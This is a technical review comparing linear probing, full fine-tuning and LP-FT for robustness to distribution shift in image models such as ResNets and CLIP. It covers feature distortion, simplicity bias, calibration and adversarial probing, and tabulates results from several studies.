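The modified probes improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. On DomainNet and Living-17, none beat the ordinary probe by more than 0.2 points, and the averaged probes lost a point on Living-17. The CIFAR-10 gain is also smaller when measured against full fine-tuning, which already slightly outperformed ordinary LP-FT there. With a larger backbone, a ResNet-101 pretrained with SimCLR, the gain nearly disappeared. Ordinary LP-FT averaged 92.9% on the two CIFAR-10 OOD tests, and the best modified version averaged 93.3%.

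### Could feature distortion explain these results?

The dominoes results also fit the distortion account. Full fine-tuning from a random head might damage the pretrained features that recognise photographs, leaving the digits as the best remaining cue. In the two-signal calculation, the growing reliance on the digit is a feature change, so the same run can count as an example of either simplicity bias or feature distortion.

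Trivedi and colleagues base their reply on the CKA scores. Virtual adversarial probing raised OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0%, while CKA barely changed, from 0.785 to 0.784. They conclude that reduced feature distortion can't fully explain the benefit.

This is good evidence against the idea that the total amount of feature change determines robustness. It is weaker evidence against the distortion account, which attributes the harm to uneven change, because CKA on ID images does not measure how OOD features changed. Kumar and colleagues' theory also allows two heads to differ in quality before fine-tuning starts. With the backbone still frozen, the three modified probes were 0.6 to 1.7 points better than the ordinary probe on the CIFAR-10 OOD tests.

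The scores don't establish simplicity bias as the cause either. The CIFAR-10 images had no planted digit, and Trivedi and colleagues didn't measure whether the modified probes used more complex features. The perturbations may have helped as general regularisation, by discouraging the model from fitting its training data too closely. Virtual adversarial probing also raised ID accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1%, so part of its OOD gain could come from a classifier that was better in general. That is less likely for the other two probes, whose OOD accuracy rose while ID accuracy hardly changed.

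### Corrupted and adversarial images

Trivedi and colleagues turned to simplicity bias partly because LP-FT did not perform best on every robustness test. One test applied fifteen common corruptions, such as noise and blur, to ID images, and another applied ten corruptions chosen to look different from those. A third used tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. For DomainNet, corrupted photographs replaced the second set of corruptions. These are the accuracies in per cent.

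| Training data | Test | LP | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Common corruptions | 69.1 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other corruptions | 65.5 | 75.5 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| DomainNet | Corrupted sketches | 60.2 | 51.9 | 63.4 |
| DomainNet | Corrupted photographs | 60.2 | 27.4 | 59.8 |
| DomainNet | Attack | 17.7 | 41.6 | 19.3 |
| Living-17 | Common corruptions | 70.1 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
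| Living-17 | Other corruptions | 73.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Living-17 | Attack | 23.5 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

LP-FT was the most accurate on both sets of corruptions for Living-17 and on corrupted sketches for DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat it by five to eight points. LP-FT was not the best method against attacks on any dataset, and the same study found that it wasn't always the best calibrated.

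Trivedi and colleagues suggest that LP-FT may stay too close to the probe to learn the complex, task-specific features needed for these tests. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, where the features changed most. Virtual adversarial probing also helped LP-FT most on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy to 74.4% on common corruptions and 73.2% on the others. But it raised accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

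The attack results are hard to reconcile with simplicity bias as Shah and colleagues describe it. They argue that a network relying on one simple feature should be easy to fool, because an attacker has to alter only that feature. Full fine-tuning showed by far the strongest simplicity bias on the dominoes among the methods that used pretraining. It should therefore have been the easiest to attack, but on CIFAR-10 and DomainNet it was the hardest. (On CIFAR-10 the attacks defeated all three methods almost completely, so most of the evidence comes from DomainNet.)

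### Useful features that the head ignores

A network may have learned to recognise the photograph even if its predictions don't depend on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a method that reverses the order of LP-FT. They trained the whole network on data with a misleading cue, then froze the backbone, discarded the head and fitted a new one to a small set of examples in which the cue was no longer informative.

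One of their tests was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 98.1% accuracy on average but only 74.9% on its worst combination of bird and background. A new head raised accuracy on the worst combination to 92.9% and lowered the average to 94.2%. The backbone already had the information needed to recognise the birds, but the original head gave too much weight to the background.

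Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images like those Shah and colleagues used. Even when the simple digit matched the label in every training image, and the networks misclassified every test image where the two disagreed, a new head could often recover the complex half. This worked when the complex half was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a CIFAR-10 photograph, a new head did not reach high accuracy unless the digit disagreed with the label in at least 1% of the training images. So a network can fail to learn a complex feature at all, but only in the most extreme of these cases.

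This result supports the claim that the head can determine which available features a network uses. But the distortion account also predicts that a new head would recover much of the lost accuracy, so the result doesn't favour either account.

Last-layer retraining has an advantage over LP-FT because its new head learns from balanced examples, while the probe in LP-FT learns from the same biased data as the rest of the network. But balanced examples may not be enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that the retrained networks remained susceptible to misleading cues.

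### Shortcuts in the probe itself

Linear probes also have a simplicity bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) defines simple features as the directions along which the backbone's output varies most, which differs from Shah and colleagues' definition. If the features have variance λ along some direction, a head whose score has a standard deviation of a along it incurs a penalty of a²/λ under the usual penalty on squared weights. A direction with a hundred times the variance therefore incurs a hundredth of the penalty for the same spread in the score. The same preference appears without a penalty when gradient descent fits data that a linear head can separate perfectly.

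Whitening removes this preference by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to already fine-tuned backbones, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour and the misleading cue is gender. It made no clear difference on MultiNLI, a language task where the misleading cue is a negation word. They suggest that negation may not be a simple feature and that the task may sometimes require it.

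*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) also trains a head to avoid shortcuts. It uses a deliberately biased classifier to find examples that break the usual pattern, then trains the final head so that small groups count as much as large ones. Like the whitening study, it doesn't continue to full fine-tuning. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have started full fine-tuning from such a probe and tested the result on shifted data.

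Whitening would make that test difficult to interpret. Among all heads that separate the training examples by a given margin, the ordinary max-margin probe has the smallest norm, so a whitened probe with the same margin has a norm at least as large when converted back to the original features. Unless the experiment rescaled the heads to the same norm, any improvement after fine-tuning could come from the features the whitened probe uses or from its norm.

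### Adversarially trained probes

Researchers have tested full fine-tuning after a modified probe more thoroughly for adversarial attacks. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on attacked images and then fine-tuned the whole network on such images. Unlike Trivedi and colleagues, they altered the pixels and used a backbone whose pretraining had also included attacks.

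Accuracy under attack averaged 40.0% across five datasets when fine-tuning started from a random head and 46.3% when it started from the adversarially trained probe. Hua and colleagues also tried an ordinary probe on two of the datasets, which separates the benefit of probing first from the benefit of what the probe has learned.

| Starting head for adversarial fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 under attack | Caltech256 under attack |
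|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.1 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary probe | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Adversarially trained probe | 60.9 | 55.4 |

Both steps helped on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary probe made almost no difference, while the adversarially trained one added 1.5 points. The kind of probe therefore mattered, even though full fine-tuning on attacked images followed in every case.

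The largest gain was on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds, where accuracy under attack rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. But the adversarially trained probe alone already had 45.5%, so fine-tuning kept its robustness but barely increased it. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, repeated the experiment on this dataset at two attack strengths. Under the weaker attack, the probe alone reached 69.0%, full fine-tuning from a random head 39.3%, and probing followed by fine-tuning 64.6%. Under an attack twice as strong, the figures were 34.2%, 24.5% and 36.6%, in the same order. Starting from the probe instead of a random head helped greatly in both cases, although under the weaker attack fine-tuning reduced the probe's robustness somewhat.

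A probe can use only the features the backbone has already learned. When Hua and colleagues switched to a backbone from ordinary pretraining, adversarial probing gave less than 5% accuracy under attack on both datasets they tried, and full fine-tuning became the best method.

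## Calibration: a cause of robustness or a side effect

Probing increases the size of the head's weights, which can make a network more confident. LP-FT may therefore change calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* that good calibration on ID data helps produce good accuracy on OOD data.

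It is plausible that the head's confidence at the start of full fine-tuning affects how the features change. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the finished network does better on shifted data because its confidence is well calibrated, which simple arithmetic rules out.

### Measuring calibration

A network's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the category it predicts. To measure calibration, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

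| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 10 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
| 55% | 10 | 3 (30%) | 25 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 25, or 10 points, and the MCE is 25 points. Two more correct answers in the last bin would lower the ECE by 2 points and the MCE by 15, so a few predictions can determine the MCE. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the ECE depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets.

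Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training. It divides all of the network's scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two categories, a lead of 3 points gives 95% confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the lead to 1.5, which lowers confidence to 82%. Researchers usually choose T using held-out ID data.

### The finished network

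Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by the same positive number, T. This can correct the network's calibration without changing its predictions, because the highest-scoring category stays the same. The finished network's overconfidence therefore can't explain its accuracy on shifted data. The final size of its head can't explain it either, because dividing the scores by T is the same as dividing the head's weights and constants by T, as Tomihari and Sato point out.

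In an example with real networks, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on the four shifted datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, plus ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions. All figures are percentages, and the OOD figures are averages over the five datasets.

| Measure | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 57.5 | 59.9 |
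| ID ECE | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| ID ECE after temperature scaling | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| OOD ECE | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| OOD ECE after temperature scaling | 12.6 | 9.8 |

Temperature scaling reduced LP-FT's advantage in OOD calibration from 7.2 points to 2.8, while its 2.4-point lead in accuracy stayed the same. If an overconfident network gets more answers right while its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls, so the accuracy lead could account for about a third of LP-FT's original 7.2-point advantage in calibration.

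This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of probing, because full fine-tuning started from CLIP's text-based head and ran for ten epochs, while LP-FT started from a random head and split ten epochs between its two stages. The size of the accuracy lead is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists lower accuracies for LP-FT, which would shrink its lead on the four ImageNet variants from 2.6 points to 0.7. With CLIP's ResNet-50, LP-FT was slightly less accurate on OOD data than full fine-tuning (41.6% against 42.0%) and had a higher ECE (32.7% against 28.0%).

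### Does a large head cause overconfidence?

Tomihari and Sato argue that the large head from linear probing can harm calibration and that temperature scaling can correct this. They measured both calibration errors on RTE, as percentages on ID test data.

| Measure on RTE | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Head norm | 0.78 | 31.0 |
| ECE | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| MCE | 53.1 | 64.0 |
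| MCE after temperature scaling | 25.9 | 13.9 |

The head norms differ about fortyfold, but the ECEs before scaling differ by only half a point, less than the variation between runs. A network can evidently become very overconfident without a large head. Its confidence depends on the gap between its scores, which the head and features produce together. Full fine-tuning kept the head small but moved the features much further than LP-FT did, so it could produce large gaps through the features.

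The MCE was 11 points higher for LP-FT before scaling, which gives more support to the idea that a large head harms calibration. However, this is weak evidence because the standard deviation across runs was about 8 points for each method. The RTE test set also has only 277 examples, which Tomihari and Sato divided into 15 bins, and overconfident networks put most of their predictions in the top bin, leaving few for the others.

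Other tasks help separate confidence from calibration error. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The last two columns use this sum as a rough estimate of average confidence.

| Task | Head norm after probing | ECE, FT | ECE, LP-FT | Estimated confidence, FT | Estimated confidence, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 11 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 99 | 98 |
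| BoolQ | 13 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 92 | 98 |
| CB | 25 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 97 | 99 |
| RTE | 31 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 96 | 98 |
| WiC | 32 | 25.9 | 29.5 | 92 | 96 |
| SST-2 | 132 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 97 | 100 |

LP-FT seems to have been more confident on five of the six tasks, but the difference doesn't follow the head norm. It was largest on BoolQ, which had one of the smallest probed heads. SST-2 had by far the largest head, but LP-FT was right 94.5% of the time there, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 5.5 points, which left little room for a higher ECE. Head size may therefore contribute to overconfidence, but it is a poor predictor of calibration error.

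Temperature scaling reduced the ECE for both methods on all six tasks, though only slightly on CB, where Tomihari and Sato had just 25 validation examples to choose the temperature. They tested calibration only on ID data, so these results can't show how calibration relates to robustness.

### Accurate but badly calibrated on Living-17

Trivedi and colleagues measured calibration on shifted images too. They used the root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. The table gives their Living-17 results in per cent, with their calibration scores converted to errors.

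| Measure | LP | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| Calibration error, ID | 6.9 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| Calibration error, common corruptions | 13.1 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Calibration error, other corruptions | 12.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Calibration error, OOD | 8.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 |

LP-FT had the best OOD accuracy but the worst OOD calibration, while full fine-tuning had the worst accuracy and the best calibration. LP-FT was the best calibrated on ID images and both sets of corruptions, so its poor OOD calibration doesn't reflect a general problem with its confidence.

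Full fine-tuning may have been well calibrated on OOD images by accident. Its ID calibration error was 11.3%, and much of that was probably underconfidence, because with an ID accuracy of 95.2%, its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Confidence that was too low for ID images would better match the OOD accuracy of 72%.

### Does good ID calibration improve OOD accuracy?

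The Living-17 results don't refute Oh and colleagues, because their argument is about *ID* calibration, where LP-FT did best. They proved a bound for tasks with two categories:

OOD calibration error ≤ ID calibration error + d/σ + Δ + sampling error

Here d is the number of features, and σ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after rescaling each feature to have a variance of 1. A small σ means some features are nearly redundant. Δ is the lowest combined ID and OOD error that a single predictor can achieve.

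The proof compares the network with that best predictor. The network's OOD error can exceed its ID error only to the extent that the two predictors disagree more on OOD data, and d/σ limits the increase in disagreement. The same right-hand side limits the squared error of the OOD probabilities, after an adjustment for how close the calibrated probabilities are to 0 or 1.

Temperature scaling can reduce squared error without changing accuracy, by making wrong answers less confident. The bound is also too loose to constrain a real network. When every feature has a variance of 1, σ can't exceed 1, so d/σ is at least d, which is in the hundreds for CLIP, while the errors on the left side of the bound can never exceed 1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems quite loose and rely on their experiments to support it.

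In those experiments, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP by training it to match images with descriptions of their categories, then added either label smoothing or self-distillation, which both discourage overconfidence. Self-distillation trains the network to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, so its targets vary from image to image, unlike those of label smoothing. All figures are percentages.

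| Added method | ID ECE | OOD ECE | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 18.0 | 59.5 |
| Label smoothing | 4.8 | 12.6 | 59.6 |
| Self-distillation | 4.7 | 7.9 | 62.6 |
| Stronger self-distillation | 6.3 | 7.8 | 62.5 |

Oh and colleagues found that label smoothing and self-distillation improved ID calibration almost equally, but only self-distillation improved OOD accuracy. Stronger self-distillation kept the accuracy gain even though ID calibration returned almost to its original level, so the gain must come from something else self-distillation does. They didn't apply these methods to LP-FT, but the results are strong evidence against a general rule that better ID calibration produces better OOD accuracy.

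Trivedi and colleagues found similar evidence in LP-FT itself when they tested modified probes. On CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial probing improved LP-FT's OOD accuracy but raised its ID calibration error from 4.8% to 7.1%. On Living-17, averaging 20 sparse probes cut the ID calibration error from 2.2% to 1.1%, but OOD accuracy fell by one percentage point.

More recent work also casts doubt on whether ID calibration carries over to shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including Living-17, Entity-30 and DomainNet. Some started from random weights and others from pretrained models such as CLIP. The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated on both ID and shifted data. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made ID calibration worse. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task when fitting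 a correction such as temperature scaling worked best.

### Confidence at the start of full fine-tuning

Rescaling the head *before* full fine-tuning also leaves the probe's predicted classes unchanged, but it changes the errors that drive the next stage of training. In the feature update equation, each training example changes the features by an amount that depends on its error and on the head's weights.

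Suppose there are two categories, and let the error be the probability the head assigns to the wrong one. If the distance between the two categories' weights is 1 at normal scale, the push on the features equals the error. Making the head five times larger multiplies both the score leads and this distance by five.

| Lead of correct category at normal scale | Error, normal head | Error, head × 5 | Push, normal head | Push, head × 5 |
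|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 4.97 |

With the larger head, the example classified correctly by a clear margin produces almost no gradient, while the misclassified example and the one that is only just correct produce much larger gradients than at normal scale. In a batch with nine examples like the first row and one like the last, the misclassified example supplies 23% of the total error at normal scale and 94% with the larger head. An optimiser such as Adam can offset the overall increase in gradient size, but the misclassified example would still dominate.

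An overconfident head can therefore steer feature changes toward fitting the training examples that the probe gets wrong. This could improve robustness if those examples are exceptions to a shortcut, like the images with mismatched digits in the dominoes test, but it could do harm if they are mislabelled.

If every lead in this example is 1 or −1, the larger head lowers the average starting error whenever the probe gets more than half of the training examples right. But it lowers the average push on the features only if the probe gets at least about 95% right, so a low starting error doesn't guarantee a small first change to the features.

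A probed head with large weights isn't necessarily overconfident, however. A probe that makes many mistakes should settle on moderate probabilities, even if it needs large weights to separate similar features. Its confidence also depends on the penalty on large weights, which Kumar and colleagues chose based on accuracy. Accuracy is a weak guide to the head's scale, so two equally accurate probes could start full fine-tuning with different confidence and change the features differently.

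## Does robustness depend on leaving the features unchanged?

The distortion, starting-error and head-norm accounts all predict that LP-FT changes the features less than full fine-tuning does, and it does. This doesn't show that the smaller change makes the network more robust. If it does, OOD accuracy should usually be higher in networks whose features have changed less.

### Three datasets compared

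Trivedi and colleagues reported CKA scores and OOD accuracy for all three methods. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so its CKA is 1.

| Training data | CKA, FT | CKA, LP-FT | OOD, LP | OOD, FT | OOD, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.785 | 0.989 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet (sketches) | 0.609 | 0.922 | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.785 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 |

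On Living-17 and DomainNet, LP-FT barely changed the features and was far more accurate than full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, both methods changed the features considerably, and full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than LP-FT. Linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, was the least accurate method on CIFAR-10, by about five points.

Full fine-tuning on Living-17 and LP-FT on CIFAR-10 had the same CKA, 0.785. Compared with linear probing, full fine-tuning on Living-17 lost almost ten points of OOD accuracy, while LP-FT on CIFAR-10 gained about five. The amount of feature change therefore can't predict robustness without some information about the task.

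Trivedi and colleagues suggest that tasks differ in how much the pretrained features need to change. Living-17 consists of ImageNet images, and its backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, so the features already suited the task. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning reached high training accuracy but only 76% on in-distribution test images. Trivedi and colleagues suspect this is because the model learned shortcuts.

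They also found that starting from a probed head was not enough to keep the features from changing. To get acceptable results from LP-FT on Living-17 and DomainNet, they had to use very low learning rates (0.0000003 and 0.00001) and freeze the parameters of the batch-normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals. With those settings, the fine-tuning stage stays very close to linear probing.

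The CIFAR-10 result is less certain than the other two. Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of backbone and the same two OOD tests, and their full fine-tuning runs averaged 87.4%, close to the 87.5% that Trivedi and colleagues obtained. But their LP-FT runs averaged 92.1%, five points higher than those of Trivedi and colleagues. Whether full fine-tuning matches LP-FT on CIFAR-10 seems to depend on how well the LP-FT runs were tuned.

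### CLIP with three starting heads

*Lipsum-FT* poses a larger challenge to the distortion account. Nam, Heo and Lee fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP's vision transformer on DomainNet photographs and tested them on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on the four shifted versions that Kumar and colleagues used.

Each network began full fine-tuning with one of three heads: a head of zeros, a probed head, or a head built from CLIP's text descriptions of the categories. Nam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 in every case, trained for 5,000 steps on DomainNet and 50,000 on ImageNet, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out ID data. The table gives average OOD accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show results for the probed head and the text head with frozen features.

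| Training data | CLIP model | FT, zero head | LP-FT | FT, text head | Frozen, probed head | Frozen, text head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | ViT-B/32 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 52.4 |
| DomainNet | ViT-B/16 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 58.3 |
| DomainNet | ViT-L/14 | 62.5 | 54.8 | 63.6 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
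| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 71.8 |

LP-FT has the lowest OOD accuracy in every row, six to eight points below the zero head on DomainNet. It also has the lowest ID accuracy of the three fine-tuned networks in all six cases, so its low OOD accuracy does not reflect a tradeoff between the two.

Nam and colleagues concluded that the distortion account doesn't explain robustness in CLIP. LP-FT moved the features less than full fine-tuning did but didn't improve OOD accuracy. The features of ID images also moved no further than those of shifted images, although the account predicts that they would.

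They suggest that the account's assumptions may not hold for real data. The theory's cleanest result is for OOD inputs orthogonal to all the training inputs, but a painting of a dog has a lot in common with a photograph of one.

The last two columns of the table suggest another interpretation. Both use the same features, but for ViT-B/16 on DomainNet the text head reaches 58.3% accuracy and the probed head 47.5%, so the head alone accounts for the difference of almost eleven points. If LP-FT stays close to its probe, it will keep most of the probe's weakness on shifted images, however well it preserves the features.

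Preserving features can still help CLIP. Nam and colleagues' own method adds a penalty to fine-tuning from the text head. If h₀(x) and h(x) are an image's features before and after fine-tuning, and g₁ to g_M are CLIP's encodings of M random strings of text, the penalty is

(1/2M) Σ [gₘ·(h(x) − h₀(x))]²

This is a penalty on feature change that counts only movement in the directions CLIP uses to compare images with text. With ViT-B/16, it raised average OOD accuracy from 54.7% to 59.1% on DomainNet and from 57.1% to 62.7% on ImageNet. Using a probed head also reduced feature change but did not improve robustness.

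Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, offer a linear theory that may explain why the features of shifted images move so much. They treat CLIP's image encoder as a matrix and keep the text encoder fixed. Let P be the projection onto the directions that the training images span. Fine-tuning then turns the pretrained encoder W₀ into

W₀(I − P) + W⋆

where W⋆ is the smallest matrix that solves the new task. Fine-tuning overwrites everything the encoder did inside the span and leaves everything outside it alone. Kumar and colleagues' linear network also leaves the outside directions alone, but there the harm arises because the head changes and no longer suits them. With a fixed text encoder acting as the head, that mismatch can't occur. The loss has to come from overwritten directions that the OOD images share with the training images, so features can move a long way in both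 groups.

### Opposite results on ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues had also fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on the same four shifts, but in their results LP-FT did much better than full fine-tuning.

| Method | ID, Kumar | OOD, Kumar | ID, *Lipsum-FT* | OOD, *Lipsum-FT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT (random or zero head) | 81.7 | 48.1 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| LP | 79.7 | 58.1 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
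| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.6 | 82.1 | 53.3 |

LP-FT's 12.5-point lead became a deficit of 2.3 points, partly because full fine-tuning did better in *Lipsum-FT* and partly because LP-FT did worse.

The learning rate may explain much of the improvement in full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues chose among rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, and among 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT. Nam and colleagues used 0.00001 throughout, a tenth of Kumar and colleagues' lowest rate for full fine-tuning. Rates are strictly comparable only under the same optimizer, and Nam and colleagues used Adam. In *Lipsum-FT*, raising the rate or training longer improved ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, at least when starting from the text head.

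Kumar and colleagues' baseline also looks weak beside a more recent one. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning of the same CLIP model on ImageNet reaches 81.3% ID accuracy and averages 54.5% on the four shifts. That average is much closer to the 55.6% in *Lipsum-FT* than to Kumar and colleagues' 48.1%.

LP-FT's decline has a different source. About half of it, 3.7 of 7.3 points, was already present after linear probing. The rest arose during full fine-tuning, which raised the score by 2.5 points in Kumar and colleagues' experiment but lowered it by 1.1 in *Lipsum-FT*. Full fine-tuning was also longer in *Lipsum-FT*, at about ten passes through ImageNet (50,000 steps on batches of 256 images), compared with five for Kumar and colleagues.

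Whether the head starts at zero or at random values may also matter. Under plain gradient descent, the first step from a zero head moves each category's weights toward that category's average features, relative to the other images, and leaves the backbone unchanged. A network that starts this way and learns slowly may get a usable head before its features change much, which would leave less for a separate probing stage to do. No one has varied these settings one at a time on this model, so this way of reconciling the results is plausible but unproven.

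### A task that needs a new feature

Keeping the features unchanged can't be enough when pretraining has missed something the task requires. Boursier and Flammarion simulated this case in September 2026 with a small ReLU network. Each input x is a list of 500 random numbers, and its label is

y = Σ max(0, wᵢ·x)

summed over 21 features, of which the pretrained backbone has 20. A spare neuron, which starts with tiny weights in a random direction, has to learn the last one from 4,000 training examples. Learning all 21 from scratch would mean finding 10,500 weights.

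The probe's weights on the known features come out about 4% too large because every feature is positive on average. For a wᵢ of length 1, max(0, wᵢ·x) averages about 0.40, so without the missing feature, the network's predictions are too low on average. The network has no constant term to correct this, so the probe raises each known feature's weight from 1 to 1 + 1/(20 + π), given unlimited data and orthogonal directions. Together, the 20 increases and the spare neuron's contribution make up roughly nine-tenths of the shortfall.

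Ordinary classification heads do have constant terms, and a constant would absorb the missing average here. The probed weights would then be correct if the features were exactly orthogonal. But the features in the experiment pointed in random directions and were only nearly orthogonal, so their small correlations with the missing feature would still leave typical errors of around 3% in either direction. In a real network, the size of the errors would depend on how strongly the missing feature correlates with the known ones.

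Linear probing only delays feature distortion because the head still has some wrong weights when fine-tuning begins. In LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), the backbone and head learn at the same rate, so the training errors that lead to corrections in the head also change the pretrained features.

LP-FT's test error was lowest after about 160 passes through the data, before the network had properly learned the new feature. After 5,000 passes, it had learned the feature to some extent, but the old features had changed and the test error was higher. Early stopping would therefore have kept the network from properly learning the feature that fine-tuning was supposed to add. Boursier and Flammarion found that even a small change to the original features, a turn of about four degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.997), was enough to hurt predictions.

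Their measure of distortion is the error on the pretraining task after fitting a new head. It ignores any change that a new head can undo, such as a rescaling of the features, so it measures lost information. Kumar and colleagues' account instead concerns features that remain useful but no longer suit the same head. LP-FT had a lower test error than full fine-tuning, although both methods distorted the features by similar amounts on this measure.

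Two other methods avoided nearly all of it:

- Two-timescale fine-tuning gave the head a learning rate 1,000 times higher than the backbone's. The head stays close to the best one for the current features, so its errors don't have to be corrected through the backbone. In the limiting case, each neuron turns at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length. The spare neuron started about a thousandth as long as the others and would turn a million times faster for the same gradient, so it can learn the new feature before the old ones move.
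- A penalty on moving the backbone's weights from their pretrained values holds the old features in place directly. The spare neuron starts near zero and can point anywhere at little cost. This method worked about as well, with the strength chosen from about a dozen values, but extending the penalty to the head made it much worse.

Both methods needed many more passes through the data than LP-FT to reach their best results. For the two-timescale method, Boursier and Flammarion also proved that the number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of features already learned. The proof assumes orthogonal features and applies in the limit where the spare neuron's initial weights approach zero.

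They repeated the experiment with a 100-neuron network they had actually pretrained, using 20 features. The new task used ten of those features and one new one. LP-FT now did less damage than full fine-tuning but still more than the other two methods.

Kumar and colleagues found the reverse on Living-17, where LP-FT beat both penalizing changes to the weights and using a higher learning rate for the head. A difference between the tasks could explain this. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet probably already has most of the features needed for Living-17, so fine-tuning involves little new learning that would require the head and the old features to change.

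Boursier and Flammarion tested on inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so their results are about how well a network learns a new task. The results extend to robustness only if performance on shifted inputs depends on the same previously learned features. They also show that a network can need some of its features to change and still be harmed when others do.

### LP-FT on recent models

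There is limited evidence that LP-FT keeps its advantage on current models. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues include it in their 2026 comparison on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-B/16. LP-FT averages 59.9% on shifted data, which is better than CLIP without fine-tuning (58.4%) but worse than two newer methods, *Lipsum-FT* (61.0%) and their own (64.1%), which trains the network to agree with a weighted average of its earlier versions. The comparison does not include plain full fine-tuning. The LP-FT figure is also the same as the one Oh and colleagues reported in 2023, so it may not come from a new run.

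Full fine-tuning still has the weakness that LP-FT was meant to correct. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) includes results for SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-like model. After plain fine-tuning on ImageNet, SigLIP2 averaged 60.5% on the shifted tests. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones raised this to 72.8% and increased ID accuracy from 82.8% to 84.8%. Weight averaging has become a standard remedy for such models. It is applied after training and works with whatever head the training started from.

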